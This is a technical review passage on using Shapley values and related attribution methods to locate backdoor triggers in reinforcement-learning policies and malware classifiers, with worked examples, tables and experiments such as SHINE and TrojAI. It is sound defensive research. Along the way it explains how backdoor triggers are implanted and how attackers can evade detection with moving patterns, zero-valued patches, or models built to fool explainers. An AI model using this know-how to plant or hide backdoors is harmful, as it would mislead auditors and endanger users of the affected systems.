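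In a comparison on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP. On the Communities dataset, with ten model calls per feature, the mean squared error relative to $\|\phi\|^2$ was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.0231 for the optimised version and 0.0139 for Leverage SHAP. The models were sums of decision trees with a maximum depth of 4. No more than four features can interact at once in such a model, so the comparison is poor evidence about triggers that span ten dimensions.

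More recent work gives guarantees for KernelSHAP itself. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) bounds the finite-sample error of both methods, and *Adalina* (2026) gives explicit constants for an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. If no coalition value exceeds $C$ in size, the number of calls that guarantees a total error $\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|$ below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is

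$$\frac{8C^2\, n\log n}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{2}{\delta} .$$

For 24 dimensions, probabilities (so $C=1$), an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 225,000 calls. This is just over 1% of the calls needed for exact computation, but over 20 times the largest sample that Li and colleagues use. With leverage-score sampling the constant is 72 instead of 8, though this difference comes more from the proof than from how the methods perform.

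For a one-dimensional trigger, an error of 0.1 is an eighth of the Shapley value of 0.8. For a ten-dimensional trigger, the vector of Shapley values has length $0.8/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.25$, so the same error is 40% of that length. Reducing the error to an eighth of the length takes ten times as many calls, about 2.25 million.

Other estimators replace the linear formula with a more flexible model. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits decision trees to the sampled coalition values, computes the trees' Shapley values exactly, and corrects for the remaining error in the fit. With 40 calls per feature, the method's average error could be 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's, but the trees had little advantage when samples were small. OddSHAP, by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees only to find the most important interactions,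 which it then includes in a regression.

They compared 11 estimators on eight problems, with about 100 calls per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for three of the problems:

| Estimator | Image classifier (16 features) | Cancer data (30) | Synthetic data, IL60 (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00012 | 0.00011 | 0.00013 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000035 | 0.000032 | 0.000026 |
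| Regression-adjusted trees | 0.000010 | 0.00030 | 0.0000097 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000013 | 0.0000042 | 0.0000016 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank. Another estimator saves calls by assuming that five or more features never interact. It did very well on most of the tree models but worse than permutation sampling on two neural networks, the image classifier and a text classifier. Fumagalli and colleagues confirmed that interactions among five or more features were still active in both networks. A ten-dimension trigger is such an interaction, so an auditor should avoid estimators that rule it out. Fitting trees is more promising, since a single branch with ten splits can represent the trigger. But the fit needs enough hybrids that contain the whole trigger, and when the trigger spans ten of 24 dimensions, only 5.5% of the coalitions that Leverage SHAP samples include all ten.

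### Interaction indices

An interaction index assigns credit to sets of dimensions as well as to single ones, so it can put the shares of a joint trigger back together. The starting point for a pair is the effect of adding both dimensions to a coalition, minus the effects of adding each one alone:

$$\Delta_{ij}(C) = v(C\cup\{i,j\}) - v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C\cup\{j\}) + v(C).$$

The three best-known indices differ in how they combine these quantities. The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_{ij}$ over coalitions, much as the Shapley value averages marginal contributions, but its values do not add up to the total change in output. The Shapley–Taylor index has values that sum to this total. Its second-order version gives each single dimension only the effect of adding it alone to the baseline, and assigns the rest to pairs. Faith-Shap adds a term for each pair to the KernelSHAP regression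 and uses the fitted coefficients as its values.

For a joint trigger worth 0.8, with all other dimensions at baseline, the second-order versions give:

| Index | Two-dimension trigger: the pair | Two-dimension trigger: each dimension | Ten-dimension trigger: each of 45 pairs | Ten-dimension trigger: each dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.089 | 0.080 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0.8 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
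| Faith-Shap | 0.8 | 0 | 0.044 | −0.116 |

All three assign the full 0.8 to the pair of dimensions in the two-dimension trigger. None of them recovers the ten-dimension trigger as a whole, because the credit is split among 45 pairs. Faith-Shap also gives each trigger dimension a negative value, although no dimension ever lowers the probability. These negative values offset pair terms that would otherwise add too much when only part of the trigger is present.

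An index of order ten would put the whole 0.8 on one set of dimensions, but it would take too much computation. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) generalises the Faith-Shap regression to any chosen collection of sets. With 24 dimensions, the regression has 300 terms if it includes all pairs, 2,324 if it also includes all triples, and about 4.5 million if it includes all sets of up to ten. The auditor needs more hybrids than terms, and the computing time grows with the square of the number of terms. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco also prove that KernelSHAP with paired sampling returns the same Shapley values as the regression with all pairs. An auditor who already uses paired sampling can therefore add pairs to learn which dimensions act together, but this won't improve the estimate for each dimension.

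If the auditor can guess which dimensions belong together, treating each group as a single player takes less computation. For example, the image classifier in the OddSHAP comparison has 16 players, each a block of the image. If a small patch fell inside one block, that block would get the full 0.8, but if the patch touched four blocks and needed all four parts, each block would get 0.2.

### A network that predicts Shapley values

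All of these estimators repeat their computation for every state they explain. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, a faster version of the SVERL framework, which instead trains a neural network to take a state and an action and return all the Shapley values at once.

FastSVERL trains two networks in turn. The first learns coalition values by predicting the policy's action probability from a state in which each absent dimension is set to an impossible value. Many states share the same visible readings, so the network's best prediction is the average probability over those states, which amounts to removing dimensions by conditional sampling. The second network learns the Shapley values by minimising the KernelSHAP error over many states, actions and coalitions. Its outputs are not guaranteed to add up to the right total,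 so FastSVERL divides the difference equally among the dimensions.

Beechey and Şimşek tested accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight dimensions and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour coalition values and also for the outcome coalition values and Shapley values. For a probability, a mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which is larger than one dimension's share of a ten-dimension trigger. Larger versions of the game show the training cost:

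| Dimensions | States, at least | Updates, coalition-value network | Updates, Shapley network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The computation required hardly changes with size, but Beechey and Şimşek point out that the final training losses do not measure accuracy here, because the second network is trained to match the first one's approximations. In a variant, they replace the first network with the policy's output at one randomly chosen matching state. On the small game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact coalition values.

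For an audit of one fixed policy, FastSVERL's training is worthwhile only if there are a great many states to explain. Explaining 200 states with 10,000 coalitions each takes two million policy calls, and each call uses less compute than a training update. FastSVERL makes more sense for millions of logged states, or for a policy that is still learning.

A more serious difficulty is that both networks learn from states the policy visits. The proof that FastSVERL can recover exact Shapley values covers only those states, and a foreign trigger never appears in clean runs. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are each high half the time, the example policy pushes right with an average probability of 0.4, and the correct values on clean data when both are high are 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0. Suppose the second network has learned to ignore $s_4$ and returns the same values when $s_4 = t$. These values add up to 0.2, but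 the policy now pushes right with probability 1, so they should add up to 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The correction then adds 0.1 to every dimension, and $s_4$ gets 0.10, the same as the unused $s_3$. A large correction is still a useful warning that the state is unlike the training data, but it does not locate the trigger.

### Triggers held in memory

A trigger can also be spread over time. In TrojAI's Colorful Memory task, a maze with coloured walls, the trigger is out of view by the time the agent acts. The agent sees an object in a room and should turn toward a matching object at the fork, but a backdoored agent that has seen the trigger turns toward the wrong one. The policy is a recurrent network. It combines each observation $s_t$ with a memory $h_{t-1}$ of earlier observations to form a new memory $h_t$, and chooses its action from $h_t$.

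*Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (2019) trains this kind of behaviour by showing the trigger at one random time step and using the attacker's rewards at every later step. Wang and colleagues relied on the policy's memory because it allows a shorter trigger, which is harder for people to notice.

To attribute such an action, the auditor can treat each pair of a dimension and a time step as a player. A policy with 24 dimensions and a history of 50 steps has 1,200 players. Each hybrid is a whole history, with some readings from the real episode and the rest from a baseline episode. The auditor runs the network through this history from the start to rebuild its memory. One random order takes about 1,200 hybrids of 50 steps each, or 60,000 network steps, so 100 orders take about six million.

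That is feasible for a small network, but each player's share of the credit becomes very small. If a trigger covers nine dimensions and is visible for five steps, it occupies 45 players. When the backdoor requires all 45 readings, or when any one of the five steps is enough, each player gets $0.8/45$, or about 0.018. A coarser game gives clearer results. The auditor can first treat each of the 50 time steps as one player, then divide the most influential step into its 24 dimensions.

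The choice of baseline episode can still hide the trigger completely. Suppose that the object on the left of the fork is a key and the one on the right is a ball. In the baseline episode, the agent saw a key and no trigger, so it turns left. In the explained episode, it saw a ball and the trigger. The ball calls for a right turn and the trigger reverses it, so the agent again turns left. If the policy always does this, the coalition values are:

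| Taken from the explained episode | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Object only | 0 |
| Trigger only | 0 |
| Object and trigger | 1 |

Every coalition has the same value as its complement, so the object and the trigger both have a Shapley value of zero, however many coalitions the auditor samples. An interaction index would reveal their interaction, which is $1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2$. Alternatively, the auditor can choose a baseline episode in which the agent also saw a ball. The agent turns right in that baseline and left in the explained episode, so the trigger's Shapley value is the full change of 1.

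## Correlated state dimensions

The dimensions of a state in a control task are usually closely related, but hybrid states mix readings from different moments as if the dimensions were unrelated. A cart that swings back and forth about the centre of its track moves fastest in the middle and stops at each end, so its position limits its possible velocities. The joint angles of a robot arm determine where its gripper is, so a state that lists both repeats some information. Policies for video games often take the last few screen images as input, which together show which way things are moving, and successive images are almost identical.

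*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* explains that if $n$ readings derive from $d$ underlying quantities with little noise, the recorded states satisfy $n-d$ equations, which hybrids generally break. Suppose a policy observes a cart's present position and its position one step earlier, and computes the speed from the difference. The cart normally moves about 0.02 units per step. A hybrid that takes the present position, 0.5, from the explained state and the earlier position, −0.5, from the baseline implies that the cart moved one unit in a single step, fifty times the normal distance. The policy's response to that jump is weak evidence of how it balances a pole.

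### Marginal and conditional sampling

*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three popular removal rules: a fixed baseline, marginal sampling and conditional sampling. The two sampling rules fill in absent dimensions from a random state $S$ instead of one reference state. Marginal sampling ignores the known readings when it chooses the replacements:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid s_C,\, S_{N\setminus C})\big].$$

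Conditional sampling considers only states that agree with the explained state on the known dimensions, and averages the policy's output over them:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S)\ \big|\ S_C = s_C\big].$$

The literature also calls these rules interventional and observational. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two rules give the same Shapley values if the dimensions are independent, and generally give different ones otherwise. A variant of marginal sampling draws each absent dimension separately, which removes even more of the correlations. Analysts in the *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* user study still rated that variant the clearest.

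For a policy, the random states need a source. SVERL uses the policy's own steady-state distribution $p^{\pi}$, the share of time that the policy spends in each state while it acts in its environment. The conditional coalition value is then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\, \pi(a \mid s').$$

Beechey and colleagues prove that the policy with these action probabilities has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy among all policies that use only the dimensions in $C$. A state that the policy never visits has no weight in the sum, even if the policy would act dangerously there.

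### A copied sensor

Suppose a machine has two sensors, $s_4$ and $s_5$, that measure the same quantity and always agree. The policy depends on $s_4$ but not on $s_5$. When the task dimensions $s_1$ and $s_2$ are at their low baseline values, the policy pushes right with probability 1 if $s_4 = t$ and 0.2 otherwise. The log contains a few triggered states, in which both sensors show $t$, and the auditor explains one of them.

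| Known readings | Fixed baseline | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $s_4$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $s_5$ only | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of $s_4$** | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Shapley value of $s_5$** | 0 | 0.4 |

The two rules differ only when $s_5$ alone is known. A fixed baseline then gives $s_4$ an ordinary value, which does not trigger the backdoor. Conditional sampling instead draws from recorded states with $s_5 = t$, which all have $s_4 = t$, so the policy always pushes right. As a result, conditional sampling gives half of the credit to $s_5$, a sensor the policy does not use.

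Marginal sampling gives almost the same result as the fixed baseline. If a fraction $q$ of the recorded states are triggered, it gives $0.8(1-q)$ to $s_4$ and 0 to $s_5$, while conditional sampling gives $0.4(1-q)$ to each. With more copies, conditional sampling spreads the credit further. If a trigger stays in view for four stacked frames and the policy uses only the latest, each frame's copy gets about 0.2.

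The road-sign example shows the same effect. The vehicle visits its two junctions equally often, and either the arrow or the distance on the sign is enough to identify the junction and therefore the action. Conditional sampling therefore gives the arrow and the distance Shapley values of 0.25 each, even for Agent A, which ignores the distance.

A network that reads only $s_5$ would get the same conditional Shapley values as the one that reads only $s_4$. An auditor who relied on those values and disconnected the wrong sensor would leave the backdoor in place.

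### When the attacker alters one copy

An attacker who tampers with a single sensor signal produces a state with $s_4 = t$ and an ordinary $s_5$. If the auditor's other records are all clean, none of them has $s_4 = t$, and conditional sampling has no states to average once $s_4$ is known. The coalition value is undefined. An estimator may still return some number, $x$. If the full coalition has the policy's actual output of 1, the Shapley values are

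$$\phi_4 = \frac{x + 0.6}{2}, \qquad \phi_5 = \frac{1 - x}{2}.$$

For $x = 1$ the attributions are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. For $x = 0.2$ they are 0.4 and 0.4, so the sensor that is not part of the trigger again gets half of the credit.

The value of $x$ depends on the estimator. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, keep the known readings, draw the missing ones from an estimated conditional distribution, and run the model on the result. This method gives $x = 1$, because the policy pushes right when $s_4 = t$, whatever value is drawn for $s_5$. Beechey and Şimşek's FastSVERL network would have been trained only on clean states in this example and could easily return 0.2 instead.

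Even the approach of Aas and colleagues can break down at a foreign value. One of their estimators weights each recorded state by its closeness to the explained state,

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is the distance on the known dimensions, scaled by their spread. They often use $\sigma = 0.1$. If $s_4$ lies four standard deviations from every recorded value, the largest weight is $e^{-800}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, and the weighted average becomes 0/0. Their other estimators fit a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution or a more flexible relative of it. These always return an answer, but at a foreign value the answer is an extrapolation.

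Including the triggered state in the records doesn't necessarily help. Sundararajan and Najmi examine the simplest estimator, which averages over recorded states that match the known readings exactly. Continuous readings rarely repeat, so matching even one usually leaves only the explained state to average over. Whichever dimension comes first in an order then gets the whole change in output, and averaging over orders gives every dimension an equal share. With five dimensions and a total change of 0.8, each would get 0.16, including $s_3$, which the policy ignores.

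Sundararajan and Najmi also found problems with conditional sampling in real data from 442 diabetes patients, each with ten measurements. Their linear model used only three of the measurements, but conditional sampling also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise, all ten measurements got identical attributions. Accepting near matches reduces this sensitivity, but the attributions then depend on the definition of "near".

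### Triggers that hybrids assemble by accident

Unrealistic hybrids can also help the auditor. Suppose a backdoor needs one particular value in each of two dimensions, and each value occurs in 10% of clean states but never together with the other. No recorded state activates the backdoor, so conditional sampling cannot reveal it.

Now combine two random states, taking each dimension from either one with equal probability. The two trigger dimensions come from different states half of the time, and in that case both have their trigger values with probability $0.1 \times 0.1$. The share of hybrids that contain the whole trigger is therefore

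$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.5\% .$$

About 600 hybrids give a 95% chance that at least one contains the trigger. If a trigger consists of three such values and no two of them ever occur together, combining two states can't produce it, because at least two of the values would have to come from the same state. Drawing each absent dimension separately would still produce it in about one hybrid in 2,000.

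The discovery barely affects the Shapley values. Suppose the first dimension of a clean state has its trigger value and the second does not. When the first reading is known and the second is absent, marginal sampling supplies the missing trigger value 10% of the time, which raises the average probability from 0.20 to 0.28. Restoring the real second reading brings it back to 0.20. The Shapley values are then only 0.04 for the first dimension and −0.04 for the second, which are easy to overlook. But in some of the hybrids behind the 0.28 average, the probability jumps from 0.2 to 1. An auditor should therefore keep every hybrid's output and inspect the extreme ones. This requires no extra policy calls, since the outputs are already computed for the averages.

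Marginal sampling can cause false alarms because it tests the policy in states that never arise, where a clean policy may also behave oddly. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* measured this kind of error with an outlier detector and 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 readings. In 99% of the points, all 20 readings were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, the first five readings were centred on the opposite value. The detector classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the five largest Shapley values. Marginal sampling failed to do so in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling failed far less often.

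The failures arose because mixing a point whose hidden value is 0 with one whose hidden value is 1 creates new outliers. An auditor would face much the same problem if an attacker tampered with five of twenty redundant sensors. But the test favours conditional sampling. Outlier detectors are designed to respond to mismatched readings, which a control policy may tolerate. The experimenters also knew the exact distribution of their data, which an auditor would have to estimate.

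As with the one-dimensional scan, the auditor can rule out many false alarms by putting the two suspicious values into a range of other states. A policy that just handles mismatched readings badly should respond to many different mismatches with varied actions rather than one consistent action.

### The dispute over removal rules

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for marginal sampling. They separate a quantity in the world from the number that enters the program. Someone who overwrites one of those numbers leaves the others as they were, so the others should keep their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where $do$ marks a value that someone sets instead of observing it,

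$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid s_C,\, S_{N\setminus C})\big].$$

The right-hand side is marginal sampling. The argument assumes only that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't require knowing how the quantities affect one another in the world. Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms, since an input the model never uses should get no credit.

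Aas and colleagues, by contrast, consider the conditional expectation the right coalition value and regard marginal sampling as a poor approximation to it when dimensions depend on one another. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* adds that training does not control a model's output on inputs unlike the training data, so an explanation that relies on such outputs is unreliable.

Both sides ran experiments, but the results can't show which definition to use, because each side measured error against its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct attribution to be a coefficient times the reading's distance from its mean, which is exactly what marginal sampling gives for a linear model. Marginal sampling came closer to this than conditional sampling did, on artificial data and on smartphone motion data. Aas and colleagues measured error from the exact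 conditional values. On a ten-dimensional problem with skewed data, KernelSHAP, which uses marginal sampling, had a mean absolute error of 1.182, while the best of their own estimators had 0.199.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. In their first example, a logistic regression predicted whether borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to the average in that order. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking credited features that the model hardly used. The second example used the activity of 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined a simulated response to a drug. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, since it also credited informative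 genes that the model did not use because it used correlated ones instead.

Locating a trigger resembles the loan problem, because the auditor wants to know which numbers would change the action if someone changed them. A fixed baseline or marginal sampling suits that question. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular tool for models built from decision trees, use marginal sampling by default. Conditional sampling suits the question of which readings would let an observer predict that the backdoor is active. That could help in designing an alarm for a machine already in use, because a copied sensor is as good a warning as the original.

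Beechey and colleagues give two reasons to prefer conditional sampling for policies. First, they argue that neural networks tend to use every input to some degree, so giving unused dimensions zero credit matters little in practice. But an auditor also benefits when a barely used dimension gets little credit, and conditional sampling could still give it half. Second, they argue that a change in behaviour has no clear meaning when the policy is in a state that cannot occur. This objection is serious if the aim is to explain normal behaviour, but much weaker in an audit for foreign triggers, because a cart position of −4.8 itself cannot occur in the normal task.

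Marginal sampling is vulnerable to adversaries. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), citing 2020 work by Slack and colleagues, reports that people can build models that mislead explainers which query unrealistic inputs, as marginal sampling does. An attribution that shows no sign of a backdoor therefore doesn't prove that a policy is clean. Conditional sampling doesn't solve the problem, because on clean data it cannot distinguish a stealthy backdoored policy from a clean one.

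Sarpong and Commey recommend publishing attributions together with the assumptions behind them. For an audit, that means naming the removal rule, the states that supplied the replacements, and how the auditor collected those states. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a value of 0.4 for $s_5$ means that the policy reads that sensor.

### Causal Shapley values on a robot arm

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduces another removal rule, which accounts for which quantities in the world affect which others. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) applied it to a reinforcement-learning policy in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*. This rule also uses the $do$ notation, but here the intervention acts on the physical quantity, and every quantity that depends on it changes too.

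In the copied-sensor example, suppose that $s_5$ measures a motor's speed, $s_4$ measures the speed of the wheel that the motor drives, and the two readings are always equal. Setting the motor's speed to $t$ also sets the wheel's speed to $t$, which activates the backdoor, so each reading gets 0.4, as under conditional sampling. If the wheel drives the motor instead, setting $s_5$ leaves $s_4$ unchanged, so $s_4$ gets 0.8 and $s_5$ gets 0. The policy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which part of the machine drives the other. *Causal Shapley Values* also splits each value into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other dimensions. In the first case, the 0.4 for $s_5$ is entirely indirect, so an auditor who used only the direct parts would not flag it.

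In the study by Remman and colleagues, a small robot arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The policy observed eight dimensions: three joint angles, the gap between the gripper's fingers, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs moved the three joints and opened or closed the gripper. After training in two simulators, the policy controlled the real arm for 15 test episodes. Remman and colleagues then used KernelSHAP and the causal method to explain the policy's outputs at three moments, one each from pushing, grasping and pulling the lever.

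The joint angles and the distances contain overlapping information, since both describe where the gripper is. KernelSHAP generally gave more credit to the distances, while the causal method gave more to the joint angles, which come earlier in the causal order that the researchers supplied. While the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances accounted for more than half of the total KernelSHAP credit for three of the four outputs. The methods also gave different results for the lever's angle at the moment of grasping. KernelSHAP ranked it most important, and the causal method ranked it lowest overall. Remman and colleagues call the low rank curious, because grasping the lever requires information about where it is. They suggest that the causal method passed some of the credit to dimensions earlier in the order.

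They conclude that causal explanations can agree better with human intuition. The evidence is thin, since it comes from three chosen moments with no known correct answer. The software also required them to place the target angle in the causal order, although that angle affects none of the other readings. They also had to treat the joint angles as causes of the gripper's opening, which they say is not necessarily true.

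Passing credit up the causal order is a drawback when locating a trigger. If an attacker tampered with the horizontal distance reading, the causal method could assign part of the effect to the joint angles, even though the joints were in their correct positions. KernelSHAP would assign more of the credit to the altered reading.

### Grouping correlated dimensions

Aas and colleagues suggest grouping dependent dimensions and adding up the Shapley values in each group. They measure dependence with Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of states in which two dimensions change in the same direction, minus the share in which they change in opposite directions. The distance between two dimensions is $1 - |\tau|$, and a clustering method merges those that are close together.

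In the copied-sensor example, $s_4$ and $s_5$ have a distance of zero and form one group. The group's total is 0.8 with either a fixed baseline or conditional sampling, so the two rules no longer disagree. The rules agree less when groups still depend on one another. Aas and colleagues sorted 28 features of bank customers into 12 groups to explain predictions of mortgage default. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

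Rank correlation can also miss strong dependence. Over a full swing of the cart, position determines speed, but position and velocity have a rank correlation of zero because the cart passes through each point once moving right and once moving left. An auditor who knows the machine should therefore group some dimensions by hand, such as a position with its velocity, or the same pixel in successive frames.

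Another option is to treat each group as a single player. This saves policy calls and keeps each group's readings together, so the hybrids contain fewer impossible combinations. The drawback is that two values in the same group can no longer combine by accident to form a trigger in a hybrid. Adding up separate Shapley values can also hide such a trigger, since the 0.04 and −0.04 in the earlier example would cancel.

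Grouping narrows the search to a few related dimensions, which the auditor can then test one at a time. When both sensors read $t$, changing $s_4$ to an ordinary value lowers the probability of pushing right from 1 to 0.2, while doing the same to $s_5$ changes nothing. The policy's behaviour depends on which sensor it uses only when the two disagree, which happens in each test but never in normal operation.

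## Experiments that use attribution to find backdoors

A direct test of Shapley values as an audit tool would rank the dimensions of policies with known backdoors and of clean policies, then check whether the dimensions that carry triggers stand out. We found no published test of this kind, though one may exist. Li and colleagues computed their ranking only for clean policies. The available evidence comes from related experiments that use a different attribution method, use a different kind of network, or give the defender different material to work with.

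### Finding a trigger in failed episodes

*SHINE* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work in reinforcement learning. Its defender runs a policy in an environment where an attacker can show the policy the trigger at any time. The defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like or when it appears, and has no clean environment for comparison. Since the backdoor makes the policy fail, the defender uses SHINE to look for the cause of the failures.

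The defender first tries to find when the trigger appears. To do this, the defender records many episodes and fits a model called EDGE, which predicts each episode's total reward from its states and actions. EDGE computes a number $f_t$ and a weight $w_t$ for each time step $t$, and predicts the reward from the sum $\sum_t w_t f_t$. The weights differ between episodes because the trigger may appear at different times. In failed episodes, the steps with the largest weights are the most likely to contain the trigger.

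SHINE then asks which dimensions produced the actions at those steps. It learns one mask $m$ for all the suspicious states. Dimensions where the mask is 1 keep their real values, and the others become zero. The best mask removes as many dimensions as possible without changing the policy's actions:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a \mid m \odot s)\big] - \lambda R(\theta).$$

Here $a$ is the action the policy took in state $s$, $\theta_j$ is the probability that $m_j = 1$, and $R$ is a penalty for keeping dimensions. The estimated trigger consists of the average values of the kept dimensions across the suspicious states. For patch triggers, Yuan and colleagues discard an estimate that covers more than a small share of the state, such as 5%. Finally, they retrain the policy to act well when the estimated trigger is present, while limiting how much its behaviour changes on clean states.

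SHINE's mask is related to Shapley values. The kept dimensions are a coalition, zero is a fixed baseline, and $m \odot s$ is a hybrid state. But SHINE searches for one small coalition that is enough to produce the action, while Shapley values average over all coalitions. If zero is an ordinary reading, the best mask for a triggered state of the example policy keeps only $s_4$, but $s_1$ may also get Shapley credit. When a trigger needs ten readings together, the mask has to keep all ten, while the Shapley credit is split into ten small shares. The mask does worse when either of two readings is enough, since it can keep one and drop the other.

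Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE on three Atari games with patch triggers and on three contests between simulated robots, where the trigger is an opponent that stands still. The F1 score compares the estimated trigger with the real one and equals 1 for a perfect match. The other columns give average scores for the Atari games and win rates for the contests.

| Task | F1 | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Clean, before | Clean, after |
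|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.998 | −0.010 | 0.728 | 0.680 | 0.734 |
| Breakout | 0.997 | 16.40 | 28.63 | 22.33 | 25.35 |
| Space Invaders | 0.998 | 108.3 | 832.9 | 685.3 | 835.1 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 0.930 | 17.9% | 48.2% | 49.8% | 49.5% |
| Sumo-Humans | 0.973 | 10.4% | 32.4% | 29.3% | 33.5% |
| Run-to-Go-Ants | 0.981 | 16.2% | 52.4% | 52.0% | 52.9% |

After retraining, the policies did about as well with the trigger as without it. Retraining in the same environment without an estimated trigger raised the Pong score only to 0.032. The F1 score does not reliably predict recovery. Of two methods made for image classifiers, FeatureRE had the higher F1 score on Pong, 0.936 against 0.853 for STRIP, but the policy recovered only to 0.124 after retraining with FeatureRE's trigger, compared with 0.624 for STRIP.

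The search for suspicious steps was essential because of the dilution problem. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the search and learned the mask from all the logged states, the retrained Pong policy scored 0.109 with the trigger and −0.023 without it.

SHINE needs few failed episodes. In Pong, its F1 score was still 0.978 with 20 failed and 180 successful episodes. But the trigger had at least a 10% probability of appearing at each step in these tests, and an attacker who shows it once in a 500-step episode leaves far less evidence of it. The method also depends on the reward. Yuan and colleagues regard a backdoor as unsuccessful if it doesn't greatly reduce the reward, so SHINE was not designed to find one that changes the policy's route without making it fail.

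The whole procedure does little harm to clean policies, changing their average score in the clean environment from 0.778 to 0.769 in Pong and from 27.50 to 26.27 in Breakout. Yuan and colleagues count this as an advantage, because users can retrain any policy without first deciding whether it has a backdoor. An auditor does have to decide, but Yuan and colleagues give no false-alarm rate. A clean policy also loses some episodes, so EDGE will assign high weights to some steps in them, and the mask will keep whichever dimensions matter there.

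Yuan and colleagues also considered attackers who know about the defence and could defeat a mask with a fixed location by using a trigger that moves around the screen. They tried to implant such a trigger in Pong, but it lowered the policy's score by only 30.3% when the attack had a target action and 1.2% when it did not. This is weak evidence of safety, since policies in TrojAI did learn a lava pattern that moves across their field of view. The remedy Yuan and colleagues propose, a separate mask for each state, remains untested.

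An attacker could also use a patch of zeros as the trigger. Retraining normally sets the detected patch to zero to imitate a clean state, which would leave this trigger in place, so they use average pixel values instead. The retrained Pong policy then scored 0.725 with the trigger present. They don't report an F1 score for this case, and it is hard to see how the mask would find the patch, because a zero stays zero whether or not the mask keeps it. Shapley values have the same problem when the baseline contains the trigger.

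### Malware classifiers with SHAP-chosen triggers

SHINE suits an auditor who has logs of an attack, while TrojAI tested attribution for auditors who have reference models. TrojAI's malware classifiers are the closest analogue to policies that read a list of sensors, because their inputs are also lists of numbers, each with its own meaning.

The PDF classifiers take 135 features as input, such as the number of pages or JavaScript objects. The organisers trained small networks of two to seven layers on 9,000 benign and 10,982 malicious files. To make a trigger, they took the 3 to 30 features that SHAP ranked highest in a clean model and set each to either its most common or its least common value in the data. They inserted this pattern into some of the benign training files without changing the labels. The network could then learn to associate the pattern with benign files, so it may classify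 a malicious file with the pattern as benign. The organisers kept only altered feature lists that they could turn back into valid PDF files.

A team from Boston University built detectors from gradients, which measure how fast a network's output or training loss changes as each input changes. The simplest attribution multiplies each input by its gradient. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $b$ to the explained input $x$:

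$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

Integrated gradients add up to the total change in output, as Shapley values do, and they can split a joint trigger in the same way. Take a smooth trigger on $k$ inputs, each 0 in the baseline and 1 when it has its trigger value, with the output

$$f(x) = 0.2 + 0.8\,x_1 x_2 \cdots x_k .$$

At the triggered input, each integrated gradient is $0.8\int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}d\alpha = 0.8/k$, which equals the Shapley value. Multiplying input by gradient gives each trigger input the full 0.8, much like replacing one reading at a time. But gradients can miss a sharp trigger. The example policy's output is flat on both sides of $t$, so the gradient is zero at any reading of $s_4$ other than $t$.

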